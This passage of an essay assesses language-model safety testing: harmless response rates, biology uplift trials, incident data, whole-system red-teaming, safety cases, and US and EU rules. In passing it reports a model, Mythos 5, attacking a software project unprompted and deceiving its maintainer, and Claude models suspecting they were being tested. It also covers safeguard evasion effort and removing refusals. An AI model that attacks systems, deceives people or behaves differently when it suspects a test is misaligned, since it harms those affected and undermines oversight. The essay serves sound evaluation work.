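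Suppose the software recommends releasing 70 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If the judge overrules 7 of those recommendations in one group and 21 in the other, the court releases 63 people from the first group and 49 from the second. The guarantee of equal release rates therefore doesn't hold for the court's decisions, even though it holds for the software's recommendations.

A harmless response rate similarly covers the prompt, the model and the response, but not who reads the response, what other tools that person has, or who might stop them.

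Selbst and colleagues also warn that a new measuring tool can lead people to favor whatever it measures. For example, a risk score used in sentencing estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, which bears on keeping dangerous people locked up. That is only one of at least seven reasons for punishment, and a court that relies on the score may neglect others, such as rehabilitation. Selbst and colleagues borrow the term "closure by redefinition of the problem" for redefining a problem to fit an existing solution. For language models, the equivalent charge would be that safety research has narrowed to what its tests can score.

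The most direct evidence comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind survey that divides safety tests into three layers. For misinformation, tests at the capability layer measure how often a model gets facts wrong. Tests at the human interaction layer measure whether people believe the errors, which may depend on how an app labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, researchers study effects such as a loss of trust in the news.

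The survey found that most tests were at the capability layer and few were at the other two. Three-quarters of the tests examined only text. Coverage within individual subjects was also narrow. About 14 of the 83 tests for unfair or toxic portrayals of groups covered stereotypes linking men and women to occupations, and the tests of discrimination neglected traits such as age, religion and disability.

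The survey is good evidence of an imbalance but weaker evidence of narrowing, which is a change over time, because it describes only one moment, October 2023. That was less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and few researchers could have finished a study of its effects on society by then. The survey also can't show that convenience caused the imbalance, though Weidinger and colleagues think the tests developers published with their new models were partly responsible.

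Most safety benchmarks still rely on pass-fail rates, but Anthropic and OpenAI now also publish results for whole conversations, adaptive attacks and agents' actions. Their tests cover much more of models' behavior than they did in 2023, though their coverage of how people use the models is still much more limited.

### The case for testing models

None of these critics wants developers to stop testing models. Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient", and developers acknowledge similar limits in their own results. Anthropic called its Fable 5 figures a snapshot, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard cases do not represent ordinary traffic. Someone who accepts these points can still make a good case for harmless response rates.

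The tests are easy to repeat, so they are good for detecting changes. For example, when further training on harmless data weakened Llama 2's refusals, its failures on 330 requests rose from about 5 to 77. An imperfect judge can detect such a change as long as its errors stay about the same from one version to the next. A developer can also run the test before release, when there are no users or incidents to study.

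Model tests also measure a real layer of protection. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 5% of harmful requests, and a separate classifier misses 10% of harmful responses. If the errors are independent, harmful help reaches the user on 0.5% of requests. Reducing the model's failure rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the combined rate to 0.05%. The actual benefit would probably be smaller, because disguising a request in a way that gets past the model may also get the response past the classifier.

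A model with other safeguards can be safe without a good score, although defenders of these measures sometimes call a good score necessary for safety, if not sufficient. For example, a developer could reasonably offer a permissive model to vetted security researchers and rely on monitoring. A good score is closer to necessary for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers with no classifier, account monitoring or identity check. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

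Anyone with an open model's weights can train its refusals away, so the score applies only to unaltered copies. It is useful to a company building a homework helper on such a model. A test of the model's abilities with its refusals removed is more relevant for estimating what a determined attacker could do.

For some harms, the response itself causes much of the damage. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal person to die, that person may have no safeguard equivalent to an email scanner. The conversation also often contains much of the context the model needs. For such harms, testing the model's responses, preferably over whole conversations, comes close to measuring the harm.

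### Four alternatives

Researchers have four main ways to learn what a harmless response rate leaves out. The first three produce measurements, and the fourth combines measurements into an argument.

| Method | What it examines | Main costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate | Responses to a fixed set of requests | Writing prompts and checking the judge | Who is asking and what they do next |
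| Uplift trial | How much a model improves people's success at a task | Months of work with paid participants | Kinds of user and models not in the trial |
| Incident and usage data | Harm and attempted harm in real use | Monitoring, investigation and loss of privacy | Misuse that nobody notices, and copies outside the developer's control |
| Expert red-teaming of the whole system | Effort needed to get past all the safeguards | Skilled testers' time | Methods the testers don't try, and harm nobody requested |
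| Safety case | Whether the evidence supports a claim about risk | Work by several kinds of expert, with regular updates | Anything its assumptions wrongly exclude |

### An uplift trial in a laboratory

In an uplift trial, as in a trial of a medicine, researchers randomly choose which participants get access to a model, then compare their success with that of the other participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to complete tasks that represent the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

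All participants could use the internet, including YouTube. The 77 people in one group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76. Participants received no protocol or help from staff, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the results did not know which group a sample came from.

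The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus (a modified one carrying a fluorescent marker).

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models got that far.

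The main result does not show that the models were useless, because few people finished and the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

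These figures are still informative because the same models did very well on written biology tests, outscoring experts on some. A safety team that relied on the written tests alone would probably have overestimated how much the models could help a beginner in a laboratory. The participants' records suggest some reasons. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that beginners may have been unable to recognize. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

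The trial is also relevant to the value of refusals, which prevent little harm where a model gives little uplift. But its results can't be applied to newer models. The participants used models from mid-2025, and two new ones came out before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since people may become better at using models and developers may combine models with laboratory tools.

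The trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time in the laboratory, so few developers could repeat it for every release. A less demanding approach is to use tasks people can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices, ten to answer written questions and 47 with programming experience to do longer coding tasks. Such a study can include newer models sooner, but it doesn't test how well people handle cells and equipment.

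### Incidents and usage

Incident and usage data come closest to measuring the outcome that safety scores are supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an investigator, unlike a model that has to judge a request at once, can review hundreds of requests from one account and may already know about an attack that reveals their purpose. That is how Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign as a single operation.

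Some of the harm has already happened by the time anyone counts misuse. The counts are also hard to interpret. If a company reports ten cases of misuse one year and five the next, its model may have become safer, its investigators may have missed more, or attackers may have moved to a model that nobody monitors. Developers own most of the data and decide what to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence of how well companies' monitoring worked, and proposed that anyone who hosts a model should have to report misuse.

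Narayanan and Kapoor also see a conflict of interest when developers test their own models. If testers find a dangerous response, the developer can train the model to refuse and take credit for the improvement. But if they find that criminals can use the model through requests it ought to answer, the developer can't fix the problem that way and must admit to releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outside groups to lead the testing and to use it as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

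### From red-teaming to a safety case

In a test of the whole system, the attackers face everything a real user would, including classifiers and account bans. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use such a test to estimate risk. Experts write a set of requests that represents a path to large-scale harm. Testers then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work. Graders score an answer from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

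Constant bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer tests bans separately. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time a second team needs to get a new account. This gives a curve relating time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer then combines this curve with estimates of how much time people would spend on an attempt and how likely they would be to succeed.

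To illustrate the calculation, suppose that 100 novices a year each spend 100 hours on a harmful project. These numbers and the chances of success in the table below are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success in 100 hours | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1% | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 5 |
| Assistant with safeguards that take 60 hours to evade | 2% | 2 |

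The safeguards prevent three of the four successes that the assistant would otherwise add, and the developer has to decide whether the remaining one is acceptable. The calculation doesn't include a refusal rate. Refusal training affects the result only through the time that it and the other safeguards add to an attacker's work. If a model refused 99.9% of plain requests but took ten minutes to break, the last row would be almost the same as the row above it.

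The most uncertain inputs are how many people would try and how likely they would be to succeed. Clymer and colleagues would estimate both partly from expert surveys. An uplift trial could improve the second estimate. Without such evidence, the final figure may look more precise than it is.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adopts this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers are meant to keep a safety case up to date until the system goes out of use. In an inability case, the developer argues that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries to help someone do so.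 If the model is too capable for that argument, the developer has to argue that its safeguards, such as refusal training, are adequate.

The benefit of writing the argument down is that other people can find its weak points. Clymer and colleagues' example depends on these assumptions, among others:

- The test requests represent what real misusers would ask.
- The testers are on average more capable than novice misusers, with comparable resources and good incentives.
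- The model behaves in tests as it will in use.
- The only way the assistant could add to the risk in question is by helping novices along the path that the experts studied.
- The developer can respond within a month when risk starts to rise.

Recent evidence casts doubt on at least two of these assumptions. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were being tested. Mythos 5 attacked without any novice asking for harm, so a case limited to misuse would not have covered the attack. A reader can spot both gaps because the assumptions are explicit, unlike those behind a harmless response rate.

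### What the law requires

The duties that California and New York have placed on AI developers do not involve refusal rates. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

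According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer can publish them in a system card and include refusal rates. But it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that presented a high refusal rate as proof that its model could not help anyone build a weapon might therefore be taking a legal risk, although the law doesn't mention that case.

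The bill that amended New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) copies most of the duties in California's law. Its wording is slightly stricter, requiring a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each part of its framework. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

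Both laws contain a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to count only the risk that a model adds. They exclude information that is available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. They also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. If the harm were large enough for the law to apply, it would be hard to decide under that rule whether Claude 3 Opus materially contributed to the flawed programs that a weaker model finished.

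Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but the definition is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer. Mythos 5's attack on the software project would probably not qualify, since it injured nobody and the model deceived the project's maintainer, not Anthropic. Official incident counts will omit many events that safety researchers would want to study.

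The European Union asks for more detailed evidence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. They may demonstrate compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For the most advanced models, the code's safety chapter lists question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of suitable tests, and requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

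The code lists training a model to refuse certain requests as one example of a safety measure, and requires any such measure to be robust enough against jailbreaks and further training. It also requires developers to list the topics on which they intend the model to refuse. Neither provision sets a minimum refusal rate.

The European Commission's code also requires something close to a safety case. Before releasing a model, a developer must explain in detail to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. It must also supply the results of relevant tests, an explanation of how it scored them, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. A developer could submit a harmless response rate as part of this evidence, but officials would also see some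 of the responses behind it.
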